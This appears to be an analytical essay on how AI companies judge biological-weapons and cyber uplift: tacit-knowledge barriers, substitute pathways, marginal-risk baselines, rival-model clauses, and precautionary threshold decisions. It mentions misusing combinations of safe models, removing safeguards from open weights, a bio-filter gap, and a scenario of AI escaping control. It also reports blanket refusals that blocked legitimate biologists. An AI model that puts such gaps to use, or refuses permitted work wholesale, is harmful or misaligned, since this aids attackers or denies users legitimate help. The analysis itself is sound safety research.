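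*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes the central claim of Brent and McKelvey's paper as a call to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. This is easier to defend than the claim that tacit knowledge is unnecessary. A company whose safety case relies on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier has to show that the barrier exists, and the Soviet cases do not show that it would stop a modern novice. But Brent and McKelvey also claim in their title that current models increase the risk, and to support that they would need evidence that people get further with a model than without one.

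### Skills that many people can learn

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors raise a different objection. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Some are routine, and a beginner can learn them in days or weeks. Others, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, take years and usually a mentor. Jia and colleagues accept that such expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that it may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. They propose asking which forms of tacit knowledge "actually gate dangerous outcomes".

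The word "necessary" can mislead here. A skill that takes three weeks to learn may be strictly necessary for an attack, yet it would hardly delay a determined attacker. Such a skill is close to what Braumoeller and Goertz call a trivial condition, except that people who lack it have to spend some time learning it.

Jia and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that the basic skills are common. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, which someone working alone in secret would lack. Jia and colleagues partly allow for this by estimating that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding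 AI-enabled biological threats* says that AI's usefulness depends on who is using it and what they can already do, and calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

The Active Site trial provides more direct evidence, because its novices had no teacher. The internet-only group's high success rate at cell culture shows that a mentor was not necessary for that task. According to Hong and colleagues, it challenges the assumption that cell culture would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. At first, so few people succeeded at micropipetting, the introductory task, that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on. That is consistent with Jia and colleagues' estimate that learning takes weeks without supervision, and it shows that even "basic" skills take some learning.

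Jia and colleagues' conclusion depends mostly on another premise, that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If so, expert judgement is not necessary for that path, however essential it was to the Soviet programme. Outsiders can do little to check the premise, because a detailed public defence of it could help attackers. Jia and colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, which makes them good judges of how long a skill takes to learn, but it is less clear how much that experience helps them judge what an attack requires.

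### Recoding the cloning task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined where the Active Site participants had failed. Nelly Mak contributed to both the tacit knowledge article and this analysis, so at least one person behind the analysis had a view on the question. But its main figures come from the participants' laboratory notebooks.

The molecular cloning task began with choices that participants could work out entirely on a computer, followed by hands-on work. In the group with language models, 60 of the 77 participants asked for materials, and the original coding recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so it looked as though 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the hands-on work.

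Rodriguez and colleagues read the notebooks and found that many of the 56 people had asked for several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. They recoded each person by what that person had used in the final attempt.

| | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose wrongly | 4 | 27 |
| Chose correctly but used the wrong method | Not separated | 4 |
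| Could have succeeded at the hands-on part | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have | 21% | 41% |

In 27 of the 44 apparent failures of hands-on skill, the person's plan could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The other 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that these mistakes may explain part of the trial's low uplift.

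They say only that the success rate with correct plans "could be as high as" 41%. The 27 people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. If all of them would have failed, the rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%. If they would have done as well as everyone else, it would have been 41%. The figure is probably somewhere in between if careless planners also tend to be careless at the bench. But if the choice mostly depended on which answer the chatbot happened to give, there is less reason to think that those who chose wrongly had weaker hands-on skills.

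Coding people by their final attempt could also exaggerate the role of early mistakes. Participants could try as often as they liked, so someone who started with the right plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong plan would count as having chosen wrongly, even though they first failed for lack of hands-on skill.

Neither rate supports the claim that prior skill is strictly necessary, because all the participants were novices and 12 of them succeeded. Hands-on difficulty still seems important even at the higher rate, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed.

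Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The older models also did much worse with poorly written prompts, which beginners often write. The researchers suggest that future trials could therefore find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but only another trial with novices could show how much of the improvement carries over to lab work.

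### Early failures and later barriers

To succeed at the cloning task, a participant had to make a workable plan and then carry it out. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at the two steps:

P(success) = P(workable plan) × P(success at the bench, given a workable plan)

In the recoded figures, 29 of the 56 participants (52%) had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the bench, for an overall success rate of 21%. The original coding counted all 56 as having a workable plan, so it attributed every failure to the bench work. The overall rate is the same under both codings, but they lead to different predictions for a better model. If a new model gave all 56 people a workable plan and 41% of them succeeded at the bench, about 23 would succeed instead of 12, even though nobody's hands-on skill had improved. A company that attributed every failure to hands-on skill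 would have expected no change.

When steps come in sequence, researchers can mistake failure at an early step for a barrier at a later one. People who go wrong early never get a fair attempt at the later steps, but their final failure looks much like everyone else's. To find the barrier, researchers need to record what each person did at each step. The trial found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but this finding may have the same weakness, because a request doesn't show which materials people used.

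A later step can also look easier than it would be for the whole group, because the people who reach it may be more capable than those who dropped out. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the virus production results describe only people who had already shown some laboratory skill.

Researchers can reduce both problems by giving everyone a correct result from the earlier step. The trial did something like this for virus production by supplying starting materials, so participants did not have to use the products of their own cloning. A future trial could randomly give half its novices a correct plan for the cloning task. If the novices with the plan succeeded no more often than the others, hands-on skill would be the likely barrier. If they succeeded twice as often, planning, which a chatbot can help with, would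 account for much of the failure.

The same ambiguity affects the historical cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the delay at Stepnogorsk to gaps in knowledge and to the work of adapting instructions to a new site, and says more generally that poor management and secrecy hold programmes back. A programme's failure to produce a weapon shows that something was missing, but not which missing thing would have stopped a different group.

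Where the barrier lies also affects how long it is likely to last. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired (at most a fifth of the original effect remained) and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings described things that earlier models could not do but newer ones could. These were not laboratory studies, so the percentages may not carry over, but wrong advice about cloning is the same general kind of failure. Hands-on skill will probably remain a barrier for longer, though perhaps not indefinitely. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, recommends the book as a corrective to the belief that these weapons are easy to make, but doubts her view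 that advances in biotechnology will leave the barriers largely intact.

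## How substitute pathways weaken necessity claims

A substitute pathway is another way to cause the same harm, either without the supposedly necessary capability or by getting it from another source. For example, someone who lacks laboratory skill may be able to learn it, hire a person who has it, or choose a project that needs less of it. Much the same is true of anything else an AI model could give an attacker. Anyone who claims that a capability is necessary has to show that attackers have no substitute pathway they could use.

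### One requirement, several ways to meet it

Political scientists met this problem when studying foreign policy. In *International Relations Theory, Foreign Policy Substitutability, and “Nice” Laws*, first published in 1984, Most and Starr point out that similar circumstances can lead governments to act differently. A government that feels threatened might sign an alliance or buy more weapons, so a researcher who counted only alliances could wrongly conclude that threats have no effect. Most and Starr also raise the converse problem, that different processes can lead to similar results.

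Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, deal with this by separating two levels of explanation. The upper level contains the main causes, and the lower level contains the particular ways each can come about. One of their examples is Elinor Ostrom's argument that institutions for managing shared resources work only if somebody monitors whether people keep the rules. The members can do this themselves or pay an agent to do it. Monitoring is therefore necessary, but neither monitoring by members nor monitoring by agents is.

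Another of their examples is the American nuclear force, which can retaliate from land, from the air or from submarines. It can retaliate as long as any one of the three survives an attack. An enemy that destroyed only the submarines would not prevent retaliation, and a company that withholds one source of a dangerous capability may similarly fail to prevent misuse.

In symbols, suppose that two combinations of conditions can each bring about a harm:

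(A and B and C) or (A and B and D)

Goertz and Mahoney rewrite expressions like this as

A and B and E, where E means "C or D".

An attack might require, among other things, the intention to attack, materials, and help correcting mistakes, from either an AI model or an expert. The intention and the materials are necessary, so they would be slices in every pie in Rothman's picture of disease, where each pie is a set of causes that together produce the disease. Help correcting mistakes is also necessary, but neither the model nor the expert is, because either can provide it.

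If another capability, D, can substitute for capability C, then "C is necessary" has to be weakened to "C or one of its substitutes is necessary". This makes it much harder to argue for releasing a model. If C itself were necessary, a test showing that the model lacks C would rule out the harm. Because substitutes exist, the company also has to show that the model lacks D and every other substitute.

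If an attacker has four possible substitutes, each with an independent 80% chance of being out of reach, all four will be out of reach only about 41% of the time. In practice, the chances would probably not be independent. A rich, well-connected attacker might have access to all four substitutes, while an isolated attacker might have access to none, so a single estimate for all attackers could be badly wrong for both.

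Confusing the two levels can lead to mistakes in either direction. Geddes found that revolution does not strictly require foreign threats. Goertz and Mahoney reply that foreign pressure is only one of three things that Skocpol thinks can cause a state to break down, along with a backward farming economy and a dominant class with influence inside the government. A revolution without foreign pressure therefore doesn't refute the claim that revolutions require state breakdown. Similarly, an attack carried out without a particular model would not show that attackers don't need the knowledge the model contains.

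The opposite mistake is more tempting for a company. Evidence that every successful weapons programme had expert knowledge supports the upper-level claim that attackers need such knowledge, but not the lower-level claim that they need to get it from a chatbot.

Goertz and Mahoney's scores for China show how a substitute can preserve a claim of necessity. On a scale from 0 to 1, China scores 1 for social revolution and 0 for peasant autonomy, so peasant autonomy cannot be necessary. But in Skocpol's theory, peasant revolt can also come from landlord vulnerability, on which China scores 0.75. Goertz and Mahoney use the higher of these two scores for peasant revolt. They treat the 0.25 gap between that score and the score for social revolution as small enough to be consistent with peasant revolt being necessary.

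They always take the highest score, so adding a substitute can raise the score for the broader condition but never lower it. They acknowledge that this makes necessity easier to support. An evaluator who keeps adding substitutes will eventually reach a claim such as "the attacker needs relevant knowledge from somewhere", which is almost certainly true but which the evaluator can't use in a test of a single model.

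### Another source or another route

An attacker might get the same capability from another source, such as a rival company's model, specialist software, a human expert or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The attack would still require the capability, but not this model. Or the attacker might change the plan so that it doesn't require the capability.

Evaluators can investigate other sources of a capability fairly directly. They can give rival models the same tests and find out what specialist tools can do and how many people have the relevant expertise. These findings go out of date, but evaluators can repeat the checks. Other routes to catastrophe are harder to rule out, because an attacker may choose one that the threat scenarios omit.

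The remedy also depends on the type of substitute. If the only other sources of the capability are a few companies' models, the companies could close them off by all adopting good safeguards, or a government could require them to. Companies and governments can do little about human experts who could provide the same help. If attackers can take a route that doesn't need the capability, safeguards on it won't stop them, even if every company adopts them. Only measures at later stages would help, such as controls on materials or better defences against the attack itself.

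Most substitutes are imperfect. A human expert may refuse, ask awkward questions or go to the police, while a downloaded model will do none of these. An older model may make more mistakes. A company therefore can't conclude that its model makes no material contribution just because substitutes exist.

### Measuring what a release adds

Companies and researchers usually discuss substitutes under the heading of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea to open-weight models, which they compare with closed models and existing technology. As a formula,

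marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it.

The second term includes everything attackers could do with the substitutes they already have. If one of those substitutes is as good as the new model and as easy to use, the marginal risk is close to zero.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much open models add to the risk of misuse. Analysts describe the threat and the attacker, then the existing risk and the defences against it. Next they look for evidence that open models add to that risk, and consider how easily defenders could respond. Finally, they state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk.

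They worked through two cases in more detail, one of which was automated searches for flaws in software. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk in this case low, because attackers already had tools for such searches and defenders could use the new models too. OpenAI has since placed a model at its highest cybersecurity threshold, so that judgement is a poor guide to current models.

Their other case was faked sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long offered another way to make such images. They still judged the marginal risk considerable, because once somebody has adapted an open model for the purpose, people with no editing skill can use it. Open models were therefore not necessary for this harm but still made it much more common.

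Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks or cover unforeseen dangers. The second limit matters for necessity claims because an unforeseen route would be missing from the analysis both with and without the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) considers substitutes at an earlier stage, describing safety frameworks as especially valuable for risks where an AI model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that a judgement about substitutes can determine whether a company examines a risk closely at all.

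Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies use comparisons differently. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety requirements because a competitor had killed more passengers. Under GAMAB, a good existing system raises the standard for the next one, whereas an AI company can use a comparison with a careless rival to lower its own standard.

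### Clauses about rival models

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Several have since revised their frameworks.

Google's current clause lets it consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether the remaining risk from a model that has already reached one of its misuse thresholds is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". A related clause lets Google judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches that of similar models.

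Google's release decision therefore involves two baselines. Its CBRN threshold excludes generative AI from the baseline, so a model can cross it even if rivals already offer the same help. But when Google decides whether to release the model, the clause about rivals takes that help into account. The framework does not explain how Google would establish that another model is similarly capable. It also has no equivalent clause for models that have reached the thresholds for automated AI research. When deciding whether to release those, Google considers only its own safeguards, the model's tendencies and the severity of related events.

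OpenAI's clause is stricter. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

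That last condition limits how far standards could fall. If every company followed it, none could relax its safeguards below those of the least careful company, although all of them could end up only slightly above that level. The condition offers little protection if the least careful company follows no rule.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

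Anthropic made the largest change, in version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026). It explains that its earlier policy was to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now writes that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

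This is why the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing safeguards against the production of known chemical and biological weapons, so the change did not remove them. Some stronger measures, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable states, are now only recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's policy has changed less sharply than the company's description suggests. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, though only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. In their view, the bigger change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the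 same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them.

Anthropic has also set conditions on its use of what it calls marginal risk analysis. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and relies partly on such an analysis to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

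### When every company can point to the others

The argument for considering rivals is that if attackers can already get all the help they want from a model that nobody can recall, withholding an equally capable one protects no one and denies its benefits to everyone else. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind this, and ask on the companies' behalf why companies should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

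The premise is difficult to establish, however. A company has to determine that the rival model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not increase the total risk. Companies find it hard to test their own models, and they have much less information about their competitors' models. Competitors' announcements may exaggerate what a model can do, and some of its safeguards may be secret. Overestimating the capability or underestimating the safeguards would make the rival model look like a better substitute than it is, and a company eager to release its own model has little reason to look for either error.

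Even a model with the same capabilities and weaker safeguards may not be a perfect substitute. Attackers may not know about it, or may find it hard to run. Someone who has only used one well-known chatbot may give up when it refuses, even though a less famous model would have helped. Models may also be more useful together than separately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will know about the alternative and find it easy to switch, and think a second model would probably give them some additional benefit.

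The more basic objection is that every developer can make this argument at the same time. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI companies to laboratories doing dangerous virus research. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. The post also argues that the practice undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

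A reply to the post gives a numerical example about AI systems that escape their developers' control. This danger is different from misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its developer has failed to make it safe.

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
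|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk from the other two. These marginal risks sum to less than nine points, but the total risk is 89%, so about 80 points do not appear in any company's assessment. Similarly, in Pearl's example of two riflemen, neither shot was necessary for the prisoner's death.

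Williams and colleagues give the legal parallel of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable, even though no single owner's precautions would have prevented the illness.

The calculation of marginal risk still correctly measures what one company can change by itself if everybody else carries on as before. But what other companies do partly depends on what this company does. If two companies relax their safeguards, each citing the other's decision, each may correctly report that it added no marginal risk, even though together they have given attackers two unprotected models where there were none before.

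Anthropic's reporting rules partly address this, because a reader could learn that the total risk is high even when Anthropic's share is small, but the rules do not reduce the total risk. Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would provoke the public and political reaction that a pause would have. They still prefer the new policy to retaining a promise to pause and then finding a way out of it, because that would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

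### Fixed and moving baselines

Marginal risk, like uplift, depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Only the second baseline changes as new models are released.

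A series of small improvements, like the one described earlier, can avoid triggering safeguards if the baseline moves with each release. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, and five models are released one after another. The company releasing each model will add safeguards if the model raises the attacker's chance by at least three percentage points.

| Model | Chance of success with it | Increase over no AI | Increase over the best earlier model |
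|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Third | 8% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Fifth | 10% | 8 points | 0 points |

With the fixed baseline, the companies would add safeguards from the second model onwards, but with the moving baseline they would never add any, even though the attacker's chance has risen fivefold. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warn of this effect. All three cite the same 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

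The fixed baseline also has a weakness. It gives the fifth model the same score as the fourth, but restricting the fifth does very little to stop the attacker if the fourth is already available without safeguards. A company that used only the fixed baseline could spend a lot on precautions that no longer made much difference.

Each baseline therefore suits a different decision. The moving baseline estimates what a single release would change today. The fixed baseline estimates how much AI as a whole has raised the danger, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to regulate all the models together. A company that reports only the moving figure leaves out the part of the risk that it shares responsibility for with others.

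The moving baseline can also fall. If the fourth model's developer withdrew it or added good safeguards, the fifth would become the best tool available, and its marginal risk would rise from zero to two points even though the model hadn't changed. An assessment based on rivals' models should therefore list those models and expire when one of them is no longer available.

Capping the total increase over time would limit the gradual increase while keeping the moving baseline. *marginal risk is bs* mentions an allowed rate of increase but reports no known proposal for one. In the invented example, an industry-wide limit of three points a year would block the second model's release in the same year as the first. Somebody would have to keep the count, and no company has the authority to do so.

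### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are the most durable substitutes because their developers cannot recall them. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can train away a downloaded model's safeguards, and that its developer usually can't see what they do with it. The case for considering other models is therefore strongest when they are open-weight. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice seems to allow companies to consider other models when deciding how well to protect their own from theft, but is less clear about other safeguards.

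The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed ones, though the gap can be smaller on particular tasks. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison from September, in which two researchers gave several models one harmless but difficult research question and an expert in the subject graded the answers.

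| Model | Weights | Grade at "high" effort | Grade at "max" effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Refused | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 70% | No such setting |

The best open models beat Opus 5 only at a higher nominal effort setting. But DeepSeek's 85% answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15, so people can easily afford the extra effort. This comparison used a single, harmless question, so it can't establish how far open models trail in biology or whether they could supply a dangerous capability.

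Opus 5.5 may well have been able to answer, but its safeguards made it refuse, while every open model in the comparison answered. When a closed model refuses a user, the relevant substitute is whatever will give an answer, even if it is somewhat less capable. Legitimate researchers benefit from having such substitutes, and attackers might too.

In Reflection AI's tests, even the weakest open model of 2026 outscored novices who had used the leading models of 2025, which suggests that substitutes appear quickly. A company that withheld such knowledge in 2025 because its model was the only convenient source probably could not give the same reason a year later.

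An open-weight developer can also decide how good a substitute it provides. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but the model still did far better than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

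By removing the material, Moonshot made its model a slightly worse substitute for every attacker who might download it. The company could instead have argued that attackers had other tools and that leaving the material in would add little. Some of the effect may not last, since people with the weights can train the model further, although that takes data and skill that many attackers lack.

The release also raised the baseline for other developers' models. A closed model that scored 85% on the same test would be 52 points better than Moonshot's previous model but only four points better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its developer could describe its marginal risk as small. The release would not change how the closed model compares with a world without AI.

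As long as open-weight models keep catching up, a claim that only one company's model can supply a capability will hold for a matter of months. The company can still do some good by restricting the model during that time, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws that the model would have helped attackers exploit.

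## What companies did when a threshold could not be ruled out

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards to a model without establishing that it had reached the threshold that calls for them. These decisions are evidence of how much the companies trust their own tests. After a high score, a company can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks the capability, but the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The company can conclude only that it has not ruled the capability out.

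### From biology in 2025 to cyberattacks in 2026

Anthropic made the first of these decisions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3. These included measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes this as "a precautionary decision", made because the model's improving results meant the company could no longer rule out the danger. The evidence included small internal uplift trials.

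OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It applied the label to the whole product, which makes sense because an attacker would have the browser and other tools as well as the model.

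In December 2025 OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item, that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. This assumption applied to models in general, so it depended less on any one test result than the earlier decisions had.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It called the evaluations preliminary and gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to training and testing, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations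 test the model.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold" and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. This is the only one of these cases in which the company later claimed that the capability was present.

| Decision | Evidence cited | Words used | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Improving results on its evaluations | "a precautionary decision" | Absence unproven |
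| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices | "treat this launch as High capability" | Absence unproven |
| OpenAI, new models, December 2025 | None for a particular model | Planning as though the risk were High | Assumed for planning |
| OpenAI, Astra, 7 August 2026 | Preliminary evaluations and expert assessments | "cannot rule out" | Absence unproven |
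| OpenAI, Astra, 3 September 2026 | Further evaluation, including automated tests | "meets our Critical threshold" | Present |

Both companies evidently thought high scores were reason enough to stop relying on their models being unable to help with catastrophic misuse, and neither waited for proof that the models were dangerous. This is sensible, because a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, which is much worse than spending money on unneeded safeguards and frustrating legitimate users.

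The more disruptive a precaution is, the more doubt it suggests. A company that already has narrow safeguards prepared may switch them on at the slightest doubt. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it had judged the underlying model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. Turning away so many legitimate biologists is more convincing evidence that Anthropic did not fully trust its own judgement.

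OpenAI settled its question about Astra in four weeks, but Anthropic has never determined whether its models pass its threshold for known weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still calls this "difficult to say with full confidence" and says that it has "conservatively" treated its models as having the capability. One likely reason for the difference is that evaluators can run a model on real software and see what it finds, but they cannot let a novice build a weapon to test whether a model helps.

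Anthropic also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. It explains in the same card that it may then spend less time discussing the question. That saves effort, but a company that always responds to doubt with safeguards may never find out whether the threshold was in the right place.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel chemical and biological weapons as low in its August 2026 Risk Report, but stressed that it was substantially uncertain about the novel ones.

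The rating for novel weapons depends partly on how rarely Anthropic expects anyone to make and use one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic gives each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful group a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which these figures would give for about ten groups.

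Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, given how many weapons programmes large states have run. He also asks how many groups there are and how many attempts each could make. The chance of success should also depend on how much AI helps. If a model doubled both the chance of an attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeded, the risk would quadruple without the model replacing any specialists.

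A few months earlier, in May 2026, Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The old definition covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give those attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

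In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the threshold's old wording, this would have nearly amounted to admitting that the model had crossed it. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

There are good reasons to revise a threshold. Mowshowitz accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. But Anthropic replaced a test of contribution with something closer to a test of sufficiency just as its models were becoming helpful enough to fail the first test, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is more accurate or only more convenient.

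Once a company stops arguing that a model is incapable, the model's low risk rating depends on its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that employed them had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

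Anthropic later had one of its models search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now considered other unknown gaps more likely. It also changed its rating for February 2026 from very low to low. The mistake did not concern what the models could do, so even a perfect capability test would not have prevented it.

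Outsiders have done little to check the judgement about weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the authority since April 2026 to request an external review of the Risk Reports, but did not request one for this report. METR (2026) reviewed only the section of the February report on automated research. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared how openly and verifiably companies report their results, and was not intended to evaluate the models.

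### Judgements in the system cards

The September system card shows that Anthropic's automated tests can now rule out little. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons. The company plans to retire another test because it increasingly doubts that the results meaningfully reflect real success.

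For novel weapons, Anthropic describes two biological design tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the abilities they track, so failing them would have been stronger evidence than passing. Mythos 5.1 passed both. Anthropic judged that it matched the top performers in the American labour market on the first test, which 57 people had also taken. Anthropic can no longer use either test to argue that Mythos 5.1 lacks these abilities, so the case that the model is below the threshold now rests mostly on the opinions of people who worked with it.

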